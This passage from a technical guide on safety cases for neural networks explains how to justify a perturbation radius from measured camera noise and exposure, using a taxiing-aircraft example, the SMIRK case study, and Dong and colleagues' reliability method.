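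With this record, an assessor could accept the perturbation set and still refuse to let the aircraft taxi, because 18 frames have known counterexamples. The open items matter as much as the verdicts. For example, if a shadow covers the pavement but not the panel, the panel check will accept a frame whose real gain is below 0.9, and the proof doesn't apply to that frame.

### What reopens the argument

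Each assumption in the argument can become false after the assessor has accepted it, so the team should list in advance the events that require a review.

A new camera model may have different noise, and new preprocessing can matter just as much. If the same camera's software averaged only the 16 brightest pixels in each block instead of all 256, the noise in each value would more than double, and the residual limit would have to rise from 1.12 to about 1.9.

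Wider operating conditions have a similar effect. If the aircraft began taxiing at dusk and the camera quadrupled its amplification, the residual limit would again have to be about 1.9. A different airport could have fainter paint, which would affect the upper-limit check but not the measured disturbance.

After retraining the network, the team does not have to justify the two claims about the set again, but it has to repeat the verification, with a smaller output tolerance if the network's ordinary error has grown.

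Field data can also show that the set is too small. An aircraft waiting at a holding point records the same scene many times, so the team can average those frames to get a nominal image, which it lacks when the aircraft is moving. It can then count the frames that differ from the average by more than the noise limit. At most 1 in 10,000 should do so, or about 10 in a sample of 100,000. At that rate, the chance of seeing 25 or more in the sample would be about 1 in 20,000, so a count of 25 is a good reason to review the noise measurements. The team should choose the count that triggers a review before it collects the data, or it may explain away high counts.

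### Questions for an assessor to ask

The order of the questions matters, because an assessor can't judge the data behind a number without knowing what the number limits.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Why this norm? | "L∞ is standard, and our tool supports it." | "Exposure scales the whole image and noise moves each value separately, so we use a gain and a small residual. A plain box of the same reach includes images with no centreline." |
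| Where in the processing chain does the radius apply? | "To the image." | "To the 128 averaged values. We calculated what the camera's noise becomes after averaging and rounding." |
| What data support it? | "The noise figure on the data sheet." | "Recordings from our own camera at the amplification we use. The panel check enforces the exposure limit." |
| Which sources did you leave out? | "None that matter." | "Haze, glare and dirt on the lens. A monitor has to catch them, and we have not finished testing it." |
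| When did you fix the value? | "During development." | "Before the first verification run. Here are the dated file and every later change to it." |
| What happens at twice the radius? | "We only tested the required radius." | "The verifier proves 190 of the 500 frames and finds counterexamples in 168." |

The answer to the last question needs a check of its own, because failures at twice the radius are the network's fault only if the larger specification still makes sense. Doubling both limits gives a gain from 0.8 to 1.2 and a residual of 2.24 grey levels. A line that starts 20 grey levels brighter than the pavement then stays at least

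0.8 × 20 − 2 × 2.24 = 11.52 grey levels

brighter, so a good enough network could still find it. Where the paint is so worn that the line is less than 5.6 grey levels brighter, the doubled set can hide it, and failures on those frames reveal nothing about the network.

The drop from 470 verified frames to 190 also gives the assessor a reason to check the measured exposure limit next. On many frames the network tolerates little more than the required set, so an error in that limit would matter. If nearly every frame had passed at twice the radius, a rough measurement would have been good enough.

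### Signs of a radius chosen backwards

Some teams choose a radius that their network can meet and write the justification afterwards. Several signs suggest this:

- The radius is a round fraction of 255, such as 2/255 or 8/255, and nobody can name the sensor behind it. Measured values are seldom so tidy. The taxiing residual is 1.12/255.
- The pass rate is close to 100% and the team has found no failure at any larger radius. Any useful classifier fails at some radius, so either nobody looked or the search for counterexamples doesn't work.
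- The value is just below the point where the pass rate starts to fall. Halving the taxiing set, for example, would produce a pass rate of 99%.
- One radius applies to inputs with different units, such as a distance and an angle.
- The radius changes with each version of the network while the camera stays the same.
- The measurements are more recent than the first verification run.

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation. A specification that covers only rounding to whole grey levels has a radius of exactly 0.5/255. A network may pass easily because its developers trained it well beyond the requirement. An assessor who sees a sign should therefore ask for the measurement behind the radius, and reject the radius only if the team has none.

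### SMIRK, a complete safety case without a radius

*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) presents a full safety case for a neural network, and the case's robustness requirements contain no perturbation radius. SMIRK is a simulator-only demonstration system that brakes a car when it is about to hit a pedestrian. When the radar detects an object on a collision course, one network decides whether the camera image shows a pedestrian. A second network, the anomaly detector, rejects images that don't resemble the training data. The safety case follows AMLAS, the York guidance, and consists of 34 documents and other items of evidence.

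Its four robustness requirements are stated in words. The system must perform as required in every situation within its operating conditions and recognise pedestrians whatever their upright pose, size or appearance. To check this, the researchers tested the network on groups of simulated images, such as those showing running pedestrians, children or people partly outside the picture.

The omission is easier to defend for SMIRK than for a real car. Its operating conditions are clear daytime weather with the sun overhead and clean sensors, and deliberate attacks are out of scope. Borg and colleagues also chose testing over formal proof because testing is more mature for networks of this type. They believe the requirements would carry over to a real vehicle, but that seems doubtful for the robustness requirements, since a real camera adds noise and exposure errors that would need numerical limits.

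The safety case does contain other numbers, some better justified than others. SMIRK evaluates an object once a collision is less than 4 seconds away. The researchers took this value from an existing design, then confirmed it by calculating braking distances at different speeds. At the maximum speed of 70 km/h, a car travels 78 m in 4 seconds, which fits the 80 m range used in most of the performance requirements.

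The required accuracy of 93% has a weaker basis. It comes from a worked example in AMLAS. The researchers confirmed by experiment that SMIRK could achieve it, but this is not evidence that a system with 93% accuracy is safe enough.

The anomaly detector's threshold of 0.004 was fitted to data, so that the detector rejects roughly as many validation images as there are outliers among them. Fitting it is acceptable because the threshold is a setting of the system, and the requirement it helps to meet, at most 1 false detection per 1,000 images within 80 m, was already in place. On the verification data, the first network made 2.1 false detections per 1,000 images alone and 0.15 with the anomaly detector. The taxiing team may tune its monitors in the same way, but not its perturbation set.

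SMIRK's tests also include something close to a perturbation radius. The researchers ran 38 scenarios, then repeated them with every number changed at random by up to 10% to make the tests more varied. They gave no measurement to support the 10%. As with the Airbus loads, a percentage change leaves zeros unchanged, so a pedestrian who stands still in the middle of the road in the original scenario does exactly the same in the repeat.

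The requirement is that in 99% of five-image sequences, the system misses a pedestrian in no more than one image. That allows 1% of sequences to fail, but the results tables use a limit of 3%. One of the two limits may be a mistake. On the verification data, the complete system failed in 2.3% of sequences, which is within the limit in the tables but above the one in the requirement. An assessor should check a radius for the same kind of discrepancy by tracing it from the record to the bounds in the file that the verifier received, where a mistake in units or scaling would show up.

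The project's approach to independent assessment is worth copying. Engineers from a company that had not developed the network ran the final tests on data the developers had never used. The requirements and code are in a public repository, where outsiders can trace each change. A team that keeps a similar change history for its perturbation set can prove when it fixed the radius.

### Choosing a radius from the distance between classes

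Dong and colleagues do give a reason for their radii. Their method, which extends earlier work led by Xingyu Zhao, estimates the probability that a classifier will mislabel the next input it receives in operation. It divides the possible inputs into small cells. For each cell i it estimates Opᵢ, the probability that an input in operation falls inside the cell, and λᵢ, the share of the cell's inputs that the network mislabels. The overall probability is

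λ = Op₁λ₁ + Op₂λ₂ + … + Opₘλₘ.

Suppose three cells receive 90%, 9% and 1% of inputs, and the network mislabels 0.1%, 1% and 50% of the inputs in them, respectively. The overall probability of mislabeling an input is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.005 = 0.0068, and the cell that receives the fewest inputs contributes most of it.

To count mistakes, the method needs the right label for every point in a cell, so a cell must not contain two classes. Dong and colleagues estimate how far apart the classes are in the existing data and choose a radius just below the largest one that keeps them separate.

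| Data | Largest radius that separates the classes | Cell radius chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Points on a square, two classes | 0.004013 | 0.004 |
| MNIST | 0.369 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.106 | 0.1 |

For images from a simulated underwater vehicle that inspects pipes and tanks, they chose 0.06 in the same way.

The reason is clear and doesn't depend on the network under test, but it supports only the claim that the correct label is constant, not that the set matches real disturbances. A radius of 0.1 lets every colour value change by up to 25 grey levels, and the calculation uses no camera measurements. A safety team that adopted such a radius as its requirement would be treating an estimate of the upper limit as the size of the disturbance.

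Even the assumption that all inputs in a cell share a label is uncertain, since people read some MNIST images as other digits after changes of 0.3. This matters less here than in a proof, because the method samples each cell at random, and random noise rarely turns one digit into another. But the method also assumes that all inputs in a cell are equally likely. Dong and colleagues accept that a safety case has to justify this, and mention that natural variation, such as lighting, may follow a different distribution.

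The radius also affects the final reliability figure. In a test on CORONET, a tool that helps hospitals decide whether to admit cancer patients with COVID-19, the estimated reliability fell as the radius grew. For an ordinarily trained CIFAR-10 network, the estimated probability of a mistake was 31.5% at a radius of 0.1, although the network mislabelled only 8.5% of unperturbed test images. An assessor has to question the radius before comparing a figure like 31.5% with a permitted failure rate.

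The safety case template makes these weaknesses explicit by turning the method's assumptions into side-claims that each application has to justify. One assumption is that the collected data represent real operation. Dong and colleagues admit that this may not hold, because developers often balance training data between classes. If a cell contains examples of two classes, they conservatively count the whole cell as a failure.

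They also recommend re-estimating the class separation as labelled operational data arrive, and dividing the inputs into new cells if the estimate changes significantly. Since new examples never increase the measured separation, this review can justify smaller cells but never larger ones.

### Whether an unjustified radius can serve as a screening test

Researchers disagree about whether a fixed radius with a poor justification is still worth testing. Dong and colleagues object that a worst-case test at such a radius shows whether a counterexample exists but not how common counterexamples are, and that almost no network is free of them for every input. Since every practical application accepts some risk, Dong and colleagues consider it enough to show that the probability of failure is below a limit.

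Their own experiment illustrates the complaint. They estimated that an ordinarily trained network mislabelled 42% of the inputs within a radius of 0.1 of one CIFAR-10 image, while a network trained to withstand attacks mislabelled about 2 in 10²². A verifier failed to prove either network robust at that radius, so both would have failed a yes-or-no test that required a proof.

Defenders of simple tests, such as Carlini and colleagues, reply that a network that fails under small changes will almost certainly fail under a realistic attack, so a failure is informative even if nobody can justify the exact radius. The tests are also easy to repeat after each retraining. The same CIFAR-10 experiment gives these defenders some support. An attack that searched for the nearest mislabelled input found one at a distance of 0.019 for the ordinary network and 0.215 for the other. These distances rank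 the two networks in the same order as the estimated shares. A yes-or-no test that used this attack instead of a proof would probably have separated them at a radius of 0.1, by finding a counterexample for the ordinary network and none for the other.

Which side is right depends on whether real disturbances include every change in the ball. The taxiing aircraft example shows how to check this. With the gain fixed at 1, the perturbation set allows each value to change independently by up to 1.12 grey levels. A ball of radius 1/255, or one grey level, lies inside that set, so any counterexample in the ball violates the real requirement. The team could run this test as soon as it had measured the noise, before it knew anything about exposure.

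A ball of radius 2/255 doesn't fit inside the measured set. It contains an image in which one patch of asphalt is 2 grey levels brighter and an identical patch is 2 darker. That is a difference of 4, and the measured set allows at most 2.24. A failure at 2/255 may therefore involve an image that the camera would almost never record, so the team has to examine the counterexample before concluding that the network is at fault.

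Passing at a screening radius is much weaker evidence than failing. A pass at 1/255 is no evidence that the network tolerates an exposure error of 10%, which moves a value of 140 by 14 grey levels. The main danger of a screening radius is that someone will copy it into later documents as if it were the requirement, so the team should label it as a screening value and keep it out of the record that goes to the assessor.
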